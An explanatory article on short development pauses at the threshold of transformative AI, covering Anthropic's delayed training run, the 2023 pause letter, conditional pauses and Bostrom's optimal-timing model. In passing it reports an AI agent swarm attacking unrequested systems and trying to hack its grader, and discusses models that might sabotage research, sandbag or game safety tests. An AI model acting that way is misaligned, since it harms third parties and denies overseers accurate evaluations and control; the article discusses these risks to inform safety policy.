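# Pausing for months at the threshold of transformative AI

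## What a short safety buffer is

A short safety buffer is a deliberate delay of weeks or months during which a developer makes its AI systems safer and checks the result before going on. It takes place at or near the point where AI becomes able to do AI research or most other skilled work. Some researchers and some AI companies favour such a delay. The AI company Anthropic made a delay of roughly this length when it moved the start of training for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, which gave it at least six more weeks to work on safety and security, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). "Pause" is the more common word, but writers use it for anything from a two-week wait to a permanent ban.

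### How companies make and use frontier models

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. Training starts with pretraining, the largest stage, in which the company feeds a huge amount of text and other data through a neural network. An algorithm repeatedly adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it gets better at predicting the data. The resulting model has wide knowledge but is awkward to use. In later training, the company rewards good answers and completed tasks until the model can hold a conversation, write software or carry out a long assignment with little supervision. Throughout training, engineers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, and they can test or use any of them.

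AI companies often use a new model internally, including for research on the next model, before anyone outside can use it. Public release may come weeks or months after this internal deployment, or never. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the making of a frontier model into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing the training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting results, deciding what to try next), and AI systems now do a share of both.

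Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Nobody can write those intentions directly into the model's weights, so developers train for good behaviour and then test for it, but the tests can miss problems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a recent incident involving OpenAI and the company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the "grader" scoring their performance. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could do catastrophic damage.

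The case for a buffer depends heavily on what may happen once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI. A better model speeds up research, which produces an even better model sooner. The rapid, self-reinforcing progress that could follow is called an intelligence explosion, and many writers call the process behind it recursive self-improvement, or RSI. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei treats RSI as a matter of degree. At the mild end, models write code for filtering data or make a chip's arithmetic more efficient, as they have for years. At the far end, a model builds its successor, which builds the next, with no human intervention or understanding. Amodei writes that AI cannot do that yet but may be able to soon. The Straits Times reports that in November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI models, published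 findings that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

Transformative AI is the usual name for systems that could set off the steep part of this curve. In its broader sense, the term means AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. In *The Checklist*, Sam Bowman, a safety researcher at Anthropic, defines it more narrowly, roughly as AI that could stand in for a human in every job suited to remote work, including AI research. He thinks substantially superhuman systems could follow within a few months or years.

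Speed is a problem for safety because people do much of the checking, at a human pace. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, raise a second problem, which is that a model capable enough to do AI research may also be capable of sabotaging it or of aligning the next model to itself. People disagree about how fast the feedback can get. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, distinguishes strong recursion, the runaway version, from weak recursion, in which AI merely assists, and leaves open whether the strong version will happen. He thinks even the weak version might outpace the institutions that have to respond to it.

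Lead time, which is how long a rival would need to reach the leader's present capability, also limits how long a company can pause. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A company that pauses while its rivals continue uses up its lead (the literature often calls this "burning" the lead). If it starts five months ahead and pauses for three, it has about two months left.

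### What makes a delay a buffer

A safety buffer is a pause in AI development that lasts weeks or months. It begins when AI reaches a threshold, a level of capability that the proposal specifies, so its starting date depends on how fast AI progresses. Its proposers intend development to resume afterwards.

Ryan Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen describe one such threshold in some detail in a roadmap they call a very rough draft, which the post *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* condenses. The roadmap is for a responsible company that leads its competitors by one to twelve months. By default, the company keeps scaling up until its AI is capable enough that, if it were also aligned, it could take over both AI research and the continuing technical work on safety, and then the company stops scaling. The threshold depends only on capability, so a model that secretly works against its developers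 can meet it, and much of the work during the pause is making sure that the model isn't doing so.

A threshold can also move. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a wait for any model substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait, with a floor that exempts harmless models. Anthropic's own delay fits the definition more loosely. Amodei attributed it to the company's alignment and security falling short of the standard it wanted for the next generation, and the announcement did not tie the delay to a particular level of capability. The delay qualifies because of its length and because it comes when he believes that full self-improvement may be near.

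A buffer can end on a set date or when the developer meets a resumption condition, something it must show before it continues. Anthropic's delay has elements of both. It is set to end in January, but Amodei has said the company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then. Anthropic makes that judgment itself, though with some outside observation. It has begun to work with embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside an AI company with roughly an employee's access. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

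Greenblatt and Larsen end their stop with a handoff, the point at which people let AI systems run most AI research, including safety work. In their version, the AI systems would also make the strategic decisions. The handoff is therefore a much larger step than restarting a training run, and a mistake about alignment at that point would be much harder to undo. The company should reach the handoff with some of its lead remaining, because the AI systems will also need time to proceed safely.

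### What it stops, and how often

When a company announces a delay, it may be delaying a training run, the internal use or public release of a model, or all research that makes models more capable. Readers easily confuse these.

Researchers can continue their other work while a training run is on hold. Lifland points out that Anthropic did not stop its research and development when it postponed pretraining. Better methods and more chips can accumulate during the delay, and this stored progress, known in the field as an overhang, may make capability jump when training resumes.

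Limits on internal use vary in strictness. Anthropic has adopted an experimental rule that for 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Staff could still use it for other work. The proposal by annawang would forbid every internal use except safety testing until a set number of days after the developer files a fingerprint of the exact weights with an auditor. The developer could continue training the same model and could also train the next one. The argument for allowing this is that blocking the next training run would create an overhang and give companies a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing.

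Public release is the most visible of the four and perhaps the least important for an intelligence explosion. Anthropic recently paused the general release of new frontier models, The Straits Times reports, and it has separately delayed the full internal deployment of one. Pausing only the release protects the public from misuse of the model but lets the company keep using it for research. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposes that no model be allowed to help build its successor until the public has been using it for at least 90 days. He hopes that wide use will help developers improve alignment.

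The broadest kind of pause stops all capability research. Lifland and colleagues' first option is a temporary, legally required pause on improving frontier models, including unreleased ones. One way to enforce it would be to require companies to use all their computing power to run existing models for outside customers, leaving none for training or experiments. They regard this as a stopgap until the government has more precise tools.

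Any of these can happen once or many times. In Greenblatt and Larsen's plan, the company stops once, saving its lead and using most of it for that stop. The alternative is a fixed waiting period after each new model is trained, during which the company may not use the model to build more capable ones. Amodei has suggested that a law should initially set this period at 60 to 90 days and let a qualified agency lengthen it substantially. He argues that even a limited wait keeps a company from immediately using a new model to build the next generation. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a trial of the same idea.

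With a single stop, someone has to recognise the right moment, because a company that stops too soon may have no lead left when the dangerous model arrives. Repeating a wait for each new model requires less precise timing, but each wait is too short for a research problem that takes half a year. The rule requiring these waits may also stay in force for years.

*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, a post by elifland and romeo (2026), describes two policies closely related to the waiting period. Under a "lag", a company may do AI research only with models that are at least a set number of months old, or that are no more capable than the models it had that many months ago. Lifland and colleagues had earlier suggested a lag of nine months. Under a "freeze", a company may not use any model above a chosen level of capability for AI research. A freeze is a buffer only if it has a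 date or a condition for lifting it.

### Other ways of slowing down

Several better-known proposals lack one or more of the buffer's features. Lifland wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, without waiting for a threshold, so that the United States can try to negotiate a slowdown with China. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group he belongs to, sets the threshold for a pause at AI that outdoes top human experts. But the pause comes in the mid-2030s, after years of managed progress, and may continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved, as Rodriguez and Cox explain in their summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario. An indefinite ban goes further because it includes no plan to resume. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) wants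 Anthropic to stop unilaterally and includes giving up the project altogether among its options.

Amodei's terms can be confusing, because in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announces the postponed training run but also calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He is rejecting a halt to all AI development, and he calls what he supports "pacing". Pacing is broader than a buffer because it also includes measures that slow progress without ever stopping it, such as a standing limit on the share of computing power that goes into AI development.

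### Enough time, or all the time there is

One argument for pausing only for months is that months are enough, because AI able to do most research could also do most safety research, and with that help a short pause might achieve as much as years would have before. The other is that a longer pause would be better but too risky, because a company that took one would fall behind and a less careful developer would then build the dangerous system.

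Either claim could be true without the other, though people often conflate them. Greenblatt and Larsen rely on the second and reject the first. They write that their plan "doesn't ensure a high degree of safety", because it assumes too little time and too few resources, and that its most likely outcome is arguably a takeover by misaligned AI. They recommend it as the best use of a small lead. Showing that alignment needs ten years would not refute them, because they never said it needed less.

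The first argument has fewer outright defenders. Even Amodei, who thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small", wrote in September of gaining "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, which is more time than a buffer would provide. Kokotajlo rejects the argument. He thinks alignment is probably solvable, but not in three months.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's main advantage over China is having about nine times as much computing power for AI, and that a research lead of a few months matters less. If so, the United States could slow down for longer than the usual count of months implies, though how long alignment takes would remain an open question. Lifland accepts that the American lead is short but disagrees with Greenblatt and Larsen about what to do. He thinks safety needs many more years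 than the lead provides, so he would try to extend the time available through an international agreement before settling for a delay that fits within the lead.

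## Why save the delay for the threshold

A developer that can pause for only a few months has to decide when to do it. The best-known early proposal was to pause immediately.

### The 2023 letter

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank, made that proposal in *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The institute called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public, verifiable and joined by every key developer. If the labs couldn't arrange that quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, strict enough that any system following them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research could continue, and the institute wanted more of it to go into making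 existing systems accurate and understandable. It also asked governments for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, and liability for harm that AI causes.

Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories in the first days, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed too, and the total eventually passed 31,000. The early list was unreliable because pranksters had added other people's names. The Future of Life Institute (2023) also acknowledged that the real signatories didn't all agree with the whole text. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that the letter lacked technical nuance about where to pause, while the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky thought it didn't go nearly far enough.

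No leading company paused. A year later Anthony Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*, wrote on the institute's behalf that the companies had, if anything, sped up. Governments had done more. President Biden had ordered developers to share safety test results, 28 countries had signed a declaration on AI safety at a British summit, and the European Parliament had passed the EU's AI Act. The letter's influence on these measures is hard to judge, because ChatGPT had made AI a political subject and the EU had begun drafting its law before the letter appeared. Aguirre welcomed the new rules but thought the most powerful systems were still largely ungoverned. The institute has since stopped asking for a fixed number of months. Its 2025 statement on superintelligence, which about 134,000 people have signed, calls for a prohibition that would last until there is both strong public support and broad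 scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely.

Amodei now wants to slow down, but he thinks a pause "made little sense back then" because he has always judged a pause by what people would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently as agents and weren't capable of serious deception or cyberattacks, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models can provide almost endless insight into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. Altman has moved in the same direction. In his reply to Amodei's September essay, quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), Altman agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" and promised to admit embedded evaluators to OpenAI as well.

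Amodei's judgement covers only part of what the institute wanted. Auditors, regulators and liability law take time to set up, and that work can start before anyone has a dangerous model. Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy and married to Anthropic's president, disagreed even about the research. He wrote in *We're Not Ready* (2023) that researchers could already learn "a huge amount" by studying the best models of that year. So the early pause would have been of some use, but the stronger claim is that the same months would be more useful later.

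### Why later months are worth more

*Pause For Thought*, Scott Alexander's 2023 review of a debate about AI pauses, calls this idea the "Surgical Pause". Alexander reasons that if the world is going to get one six-month pause, it should probably come right before someone invents dangerous AI.

One reason to wait is that researchers would then have the dangerous system, or something very close to it, to study. They can't study how a model conceals its aims if it can't conceal anything, and a method that catches crude deception in a weak model may miss skilled deception in a stronger one. At the threshold they can test their methods on the model they are worried about and on its earlier checkpoints. The philosopher Nick Bostrom expects a burst of safety progress at about this point.

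AI able to do research could also do some of the safety work, and researchers have begun to measure how well it does. As an invented example, suppose AI can speed up safety work tenfold and the developer stops for four months. If all the work sped up equally, the safety team would do what normally takes 40 months. But some tasks won't speed up, perhaps because a person has to weigh the results or an experiment has to run its course. If these make up a fifth of the work, a job that once took one month now takes 0.2 months for the slow part and 0.8 ÷ 10 = 0.08 months for the rest, or 0.28 months in all. The team is then 1 ÷ 0.28, or about 3.6, times as fast as before, and does about 14 months of work in the four months.

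If the developer took the same four months earlier, when AI only doubled the speed of that four-fifths, it would get less than seven months of work done. In 2023, with almost no useful help from AI, it would have done about four. So waiting helps a great deal in this example, but even if AI did its share instantly, the slow fifth would limit the team to five times its normal speed, or 20 months of work.

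The slow work should therefore start well before the threshold. Karnofsky thought good enough information security could take years to build, so a four-month stop won't be enough for a company that starts from nothing. The example also assumes that people can trust the AI's safety research, but the purpose of the stop is to find out whether they can trust the AI. And it assumes that capability research stops, which postponing a training run doesn't ensure.

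Evidence of danger may also make people more willing to pause. The Hugging Face incident seems to have had this effect. According to *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, a 2026 forum post, researchers who had sounded optimistic a few months earlier no longer did, and a pause or slowdown had come to seem "pretty likely". A developer or government that takes the danger seriously will probably also accept a longer pause, so starting later might give safety researchers more time in total. But a single incident seems to have limited influence on governments. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, recommends lobbying Congress or the Trump administration for a pause only if there is another incident about ten times as severe. Relying on incidents is also risky, because a model that hides its misalignment well will not produce any, and the first clear warning might be a catastrophe.

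The remaining reason concerns the benefits that a delay postpones. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If a delay pushes such benefits back by a month, people lose a month of them whether the delay comes early or late. So if a late month removes more risk, pausing late sacrifices less benefit for each unit of risk removed. Pausing early also uses up lead time.

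An early pause might sacrifice less than this if progress catches up afterwards, but then it would also have gained less time. Karnofsky worried about a worse outcome, in which the end of a badly designed pause sets off much faster progress than there would have been without the pause, and a more intense international race. Leicht similarly objects to pauses in general because he thinks it is a blunder to halt and then have to resume in a worse position.

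### Conditional and unconditional pauses

The 2023 letter called for an unconditional pause, which would begin immediately regardless of how the next model performed in tests. A conditional pause begins only if a model reaches a specified dangerous capability before its developer has adequate protections, and it ends when the developer can show that the risk is under control. Much of the debate in 2023 was about which kind of pause to campaign for.

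Karnofsky would have chosen to pause immediately if everyone had shared his view of the risks. Ideally, he wanted a global halt, backed by regulation, to general improvements in AI, including better algorithms and the production of more chips for large training runs. He thought it plausible that the world should spend decades paused or moving forward in small steps. But he expected a campaign for this to produce something much weaker. Some countries might pause while researchers moved to others, or a law might ban large training runs without restricting work on algorithms or chip production. Then, when the pause ended with no catastrophe, people might decide that its supporters had "cried wolf".

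He thought some partial pauses might do good. He guessed that an American law against training runs larger than those behind the best models of the day would probably help, even with weak enforcement at first, if Congress meant it to last until there was a scientifically convincing way to bound the risks. A patchily enforced executive order that the next president would probably revoke seemed to him worse than nothing. He had little confidence in either opinion.

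He did support responsible scaling policies, in which a company publicly commits to hold back under stated conditions. He thought they could attract people who disagreed about almost everything else. Agreeing to such a policy doesn't require anyone to give up anything immediately. People who think the dangers are far-fetched can agree to stop if those dangers appear, since they don't expect that to happen. People who think alignment research needs stronger models, or whose main concern is keeping America ahead, can keep building until the conditions are met.

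This last advantage is also a weakness. A promise to stop later is easy to make, but the model may be worth a fortune by the time the promise applies. Conditional pauses also depend on tests that can miss things, and a capable model might deliberately do badly on them. An unconditional pause is easier to explain and harder to game, and it leaves a wider margin for error. Karnofsky himself treated company policies as a starting point and thought regulation would be necessary, probably on stricter terms than companies would set for themselves.

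In the end he cared less about which condition would justify a pause than about getting people to agree that some condition would, because they could revise the details later. That seems right, but it doesn't settle whether anyone will notice in time that a condition has been met.

### Waiting too long

Alexander concedes that perhaps nobody will know when dangerous AI is about to arrive, or how far ahead the more careful developers are. He reports that supporters of a surgical pause answer by being very conservative about both. This means deliberately stopping early to leave a safety margin, and so spending months of the pause on a model that is less useful to study.

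Häggström, who signed the 2023 letter, thinks no such adjustment is enough. He compares the situation to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with no idea where the edge is. He first thought Amodei was proposing to slow to 50 km/h, but revised that to 85 after reading the November essay. He advises stopping the car. Aguirre made much the same point in 2024, writing that if companies experiment until their models are manifestly dangerous and only then consider pausing, the front wheels are already over the cliff.

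If the threshold is close, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Jurkovic thinks that without a slowdown, the median estimate for superintelligence's arrival is perhaps early 2028, with AI greatly speeding up AI research during 2027. He concludes that in a substantial share of the scenarios where the leading company fails to solve alignment during an intelligence explosion, avoiding catastrophe requires aggressive pacing or a pause within 6 to 12 months. If those dates are right, even someone who accepts every argument for waiting should already be preparing to pause.

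A second problem is that serious harm could come before the threshold. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a misaligned swarm like the one in the Hugging Face incident could take over the whole internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Such a swarm wouldn't need to be able to run AI research. Karnofsky raised the risk of theft. If someone steals a model's weights, others can keep making the model more dangerous with better training methods, so each stronger model adds some risk even if it is safe when its developer finishes it.

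The usual reply is that a buffer only supplements ordinary safeguards, and that developers can set separate conditions for separate dangers, such as cyberattacks. This answers the botnet case reasonably well, provided the company acts on its conditions. It is a weaker answer to theft, because no later pause can undo the theft of weights, and each additional stop uses up some of the lead the company was saving for the threshold.

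The other worry is that a company that has never slowed down won't be able to when it matters. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. He doesn't think the industry should be left to police itself, even if Amodei's concern is genuine. Amodei replies that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for the sake of its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the record more mixed. He writes that the company sometimes gives something up to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has little choice.

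This is a reason to practise. Lifland, who wants a much longer delay, still sees value in Anthropic's 14-day waiting period, partly because it lets the company rehearse the technique. A rehearsal can show whether staff find ways around the rule, who gets to grant exceptions, and whether an outsider could detect a breach. Jurkovic wants outside groups to lay the technical foundations too, by measuring AI progress, how much AI research is automated, and how companies use their computing power. As the six months the Future of Life Institute had asked for ran out in September 2023, Aguirre said in the institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation on Advanced AI* (2023) that the steering wheel and brakes for AI didn't yet exist. Leicht thinks governments will try to control the pace of AI sooner or later, and will use a flawed mechanism if no workable one is ready.

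Practice delays could backfire if people come to see them as false alarms, which is a reason to keep them short and say plainly that they are trials. They are also a weak test of resolve, because a company that gives up little by waiting two weeks may still find it very hard to wait four months while a rival catches up.

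## How long a pause would be worth taking

A developer that waits until the threshold to pause still has to choose how long to stop. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) calculates an answer by weighing the risk a pause removes against the number of people who die of ordinary causes during it. About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom thinks superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, could prevent most of those deaths if developers made it safe. He compares launching it to risky heart surgery on a patient who will die without the operation. Delaying the surgery gives the surgeon time to improve but increases the chance that the patient dies first.

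Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive now, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. His critics object to this more than to anything else in the paper.

### The stopping rule

In the simplest version, a developer decides only when to launch. Before the launch, people die at a constant rate of m₀ a year, and after a successful launch they die at a much lower rate, m₁. A failed launch kills everyone immediately. A launch today would fail with probability P, and safety work reduces the chance of failure at a constant proportional rate k.

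Bostrom sets m₀ at 1/40, because the average person alive has about 40 years left. He sets m₁ at 1/1,400, roughly the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries. If medicine could hold everyone at that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

Suppose the developer postpones the launch by a very short time, dt. The risk falls by kP × dt, and since a successful launch is worth 1/m₁ years of life to each person, this gains kP × dt/m₁ years. People also live through the time dt itself. Against this, a fraction m₀ × dt of them die before the launch, and each loses the (1 − P)/m₁ years they could have expected from it. Waiting stops being worthwhile when the gain per unit of time equals the loss:

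kP/m₁ + 1 = m₀(1 − P)/m₁

Multiplying by m₁ and solving for P gives the stopping rule:

P = (m₀ − m₁)/(k + m₀)

The developer should launch when the risk has fallen to this level, or immediately if it is already lower.

In his Appendix A, Bostrom gets there by writing out the expected years of life if the launch happens at time t, starting from a risk of P₀:

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − P₀e^(−kt))/m₁

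He sets the derivative to zero and solves for the time (he writes r where this section has k):

t = (1/k) × ln[P₀(m₀ + k)/(m₀ − m₁)]

The two results agree. Putting P₀e^(−kt) in place of P in the stopping rule and solving for t produces his formula.

If a 20% risk falls by 90% a year, k is −ln(0.1), or 2.30, and the stopping level is 0.0243/2.33, or about 1%. The risk reaches that level after 1.3 years. If a 5% risk halves every month, k is 12 × ln 2, or 8.3, and the stopping level is 0.29%. The best wait is then about four months, since four halvings bring the risk down to 0.31%.

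In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one commenter worried that a developer who repeated the calculation every year would get the same wait each time and so never launch. That would happen only if nothing changed between calculations, but the wait depends on how much risk remains, and that risk keeps falling.

### Why fast and slow progress both shorten the wait

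The best wait doesn't simply get longer as safety work gets slower. These are the results for a starting risk of 50%:

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk at which to launch | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 11.9 months |

The developer waits longest when safety progress is slow but still fast enough to justify the delay. When progress is very fast, the developer waits for a much lower risk but reaches it quickly. When progress is very slow, a year of waiting reduces the risk too little to justify that year's ordinary deaths, so the developer launches at once despite a 50% chance of killing everyone. If safety work achieved nothing, the developer would launch at any risk up to 97%.

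The best wait can be short because the problem is nearly solved or because more time would hardly help. Someone who uses Bostrom's results to argue that months are enough has to say which they believe. Bostrom told a critic that it would be highly misleading to call a 97% risk "acceptable" based on his simplest model. He meant only that, under his assumptions, a launch raises average life expectancy if the risk is below 97%.

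Bostrom then makes the valuation more realistic. He discounts future life by 3% a year, assumes that life after a successful launch would be twice as good, and adds some aversion to risk, so that an extra decade matters less to someone who already expects centuries. These changes pull in different directions. For a 20% risk falling by 10% a year, the best wait is 8 months in the basic model and 2.6 years with the discount. It drops to nothing when he adds the better quality of life, then rises to 1.1 years with the risk aversion. (There is also a slip in his basic table, which a commenter found by recalculating it. For a 95% risk falling by 1% a year the wait should be 31.4 years, where the table has 14.3.)

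### A pause in phases

Bostrom expects a burst of progress once researchers have the real system to study. A constant rate of progress doesn't fit that, so he divides time into two phases. Phase 1 lasts until someone can build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term he deliberately defines loosely. Phase 2 is the pause between that point and deployment at scale.

The burst comes at the start of Phase 2, and progress slows as the easy problems run out. Bostrom splits the phase into four parts and gives each a rate:

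- Phase 2a, the burst, could last weeks or months. He models it as 3.6 months in which risk falls at a rate of 70% a year.
- Phase 2b lasts a year, with risk falling by 25%.
- Phase 2c lasts five years, at 5% or 10% a year.
- Phase 2d continues indefinitely at 2% a year.

The burst cuts risk at a rate of 70% a year but lasts less than a third of a year, so it removes about 30% of the risk. By the end of Phase 2b, the total reduction is 48%. Bostrom calculates the best pause for eight scenarios, which differ in how far away AGI is and how quickly safety work progresses outside the burst. In the four below, risk falls by 5% a year both before AGI and during Phase 2c. The column headings give today's risk, before any of this work.

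| AGI arrives | 5% risk | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| In 5 years | 3.6 months | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years |
| In 10 years | 1.2 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| In 20 years | None | 3.6 months | 11.1 months | 1.3 years |

One LessWrong summary, *Nick Bostrom optimal timing for superintelligence*, summarizes his message as saying that a pause could be useful but should probably be short, which is fair if "short" can mean a year or so. Bostrom's full table gives the best pause for eight scenarios at seven levels of risk, or 56 results. The best pause is zero in 12 of them, less than a year in 15, between 1.0 and 1.3 years in 16, and longer than two years in the other 13. A pause of weeks or months is therefore the best choice in only about a quarter of the cases.

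The same few pause lengths recur because they are the points at which Bostrom's phases end. Phase 2a, the burst of progress, ends after 3.6 months, Phase 2b after 1.3 years and Phase 2c after 6.3 years. Of the 44 pauses in the full table that are longer than zero, 32 end at one of these points. The level of risk at which he would launch jumps whenever progress slows. If AGI arrives now, that level is roughly 2% during Phase 2a, 8 or 9% during Phase 2b and 27% at the start of Phase 2c. A developer who wouldn't launch on the last day of one phase may therefore launch on the first day of the next, even though the system is no safer. The 3.6-month figure comes mostly from the assumption that the burst lasts that long.

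The risk remaining at launch deserves as much attention as the length of the pause. If AGI arrived now with a 20% chance of killing everyone, the developer would pause for 1.3 years and then launch while that chance was still above 10%.

### Hurrying first and pausing later

Bostrom also lets the decision-maker shorten Phase 1. If AGI would otherwise arrive in five years and the risk today is 20%, the best plan is to skip those five years and pause for 1.3 years, which brings the launch forward by 3.7 years. If AGI is 20 years away, the same plan brings the launch forward by 18.7 years.

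This follows from the difference in how fast risk falls. At 5% a year, it takes about seven years to remove as much risk as the burst removes in 3.6 months, while a month of waiting leads to about the same number of deaths in either period. It is therefore better to reach the burst early and spend the waiting time there. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This is a stronger claim than that any pause should come at the threshold, because someone can want a late pause without wanting AGI sooner.

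The advice to hurry has exceptions even in Bostrom's own figures. If AGI is five years away and the risk is 80%, the developer shouldn't hurry at all, and should pause for 2.2 years when AGI arrives. The model also gives the burst the same strength however little anyone has prepared for it, but in practice hurrying would leave less time for slow preparations such as information security. Bostrom doubts that anyone can change the date of AGI much anyway, because it depends on technical difficulty and on investment driven by competition. He thinks people have more control over the length of the pause.

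### If the burst is small

Nobody has measured the burst. Bostrom gives plausible reasons to expect one, but he chose its size and length himself and used the same burst in all eight scenarios. How much AI can speed up safety work is partly an empirical question, and the answer makes a large difference to how long a pause would be worth taking.

The next table recalculates his first scenario, in which AGI arrives now, with his equations and other settings unchanged. In the weaker version, risk falls at 30% a year for 3.6 months and then by 10% over the following year, for a total reduction of 19% after 1.3 years. The last column has no burst, and risk falls by 5% a year from the start.

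| Starting risk | Bostrom's burst | Weaker burst | No burst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6 months | None | None |
| 20% | 1.3 years | 8 months | Under a month |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 6.3 years |

If the initial risk is low, a weaker burst makes the pause less worthwhile and therefore shorter. If the initial risk is high, a weaker burst makes the best pause several times longer, because the risk after the burst is still higher than even Bostrom's rule allows. The 50% row is especially sensitive because, with his burst, the risk after 1.3 years is 26%, just under the 27% at which he would launch. Even a slightly weaker burst would prolong the pause.

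Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo doubts three months would be enough. Bostrom's assumptions are consistent with that doubt. His burst of progress leaves 70% of the original risk in place after 3.6 months, and he recommends launching then only because further progress would be too slow to justify the deaths during a longer pause.

### When the developer doesn't know the risk

So far the developer has known exactly how dangerous its system is, which no real developer would. In another version of Bostrom's model, the developer starts out not knowing this. When AGI arrives, the risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Researchers test the system each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and a system with a risk of r fails the test with probability r.

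If AGI arrives now, the first test comes after about two months. By then the average risk across the seven possibilities has fallen from 50% to 40%. Using Bayes' rule to update on the result, the developer lowers its estimate to 24% if the system passes and raises it to 64% if it fails. A second test follows at about seven months. At each step the developer compares launching now with waiting for more progress and perhaps another test result.

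The best plan is then to set no launch date in advance, but to launch early if the results are good and keep working if they are bad. In the scenario where AGI arrives now, the developer waits an average of 1.4 years if the true risk is 1% and 8.9 years if it is 99%. A developer who knew the risk was 1% would have launched at once, so not knowing the risk causes a substantial delay even when the system is fairly safe.

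Bostrom compares this policy with the best fixed pause for an equally ignorant developer. In the same scenario, tests lengthen the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and reduce the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In a scenario with faster progress during Phase 2c, they shorten the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raise the risk slightly, from 15.4% to 16.9%. The developer is better off in both cases because more of the waiting goes to the systems that need it. This favours a condition for resuming over a fixed end date.

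The benefit of a pause depends on how good the tests are. The tests Bostrom considers can distinguish a terrible system from one that isn't obviously terrible, but they can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. Their results also depend only on how dangerous the system is, which leaves out the possibility that a model recognises a test and behaves well during it. Such a model would pass too often, and the developer would launch too early. Bostrom adds that tests are of little use unless decision-makers are willing and able to act on a bad result.

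### Whose lives count

Much of the LessWrong discussion was about ethics. Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, objected that counting healthy years leaves out other things people want, such as happy lives for their children, a world they understand, and a world that doesn't end. He also predicted that people would quote the paper loosely to support speeding up, despite its caveats. The paper's slogan was easy to repeat, and Marginal Revolution, a widely read economics blog, published the abstract containing it in a post titled *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026).

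Oliver Habryka, one of the people behind LessWrong, criticized the analysis more harshly, comparing it to advice for someone who wants to stay alive and doesn't care who else dies. He argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality and probably wiped out humanity. He thought the choice of ethical view determined the answer before any calculation.

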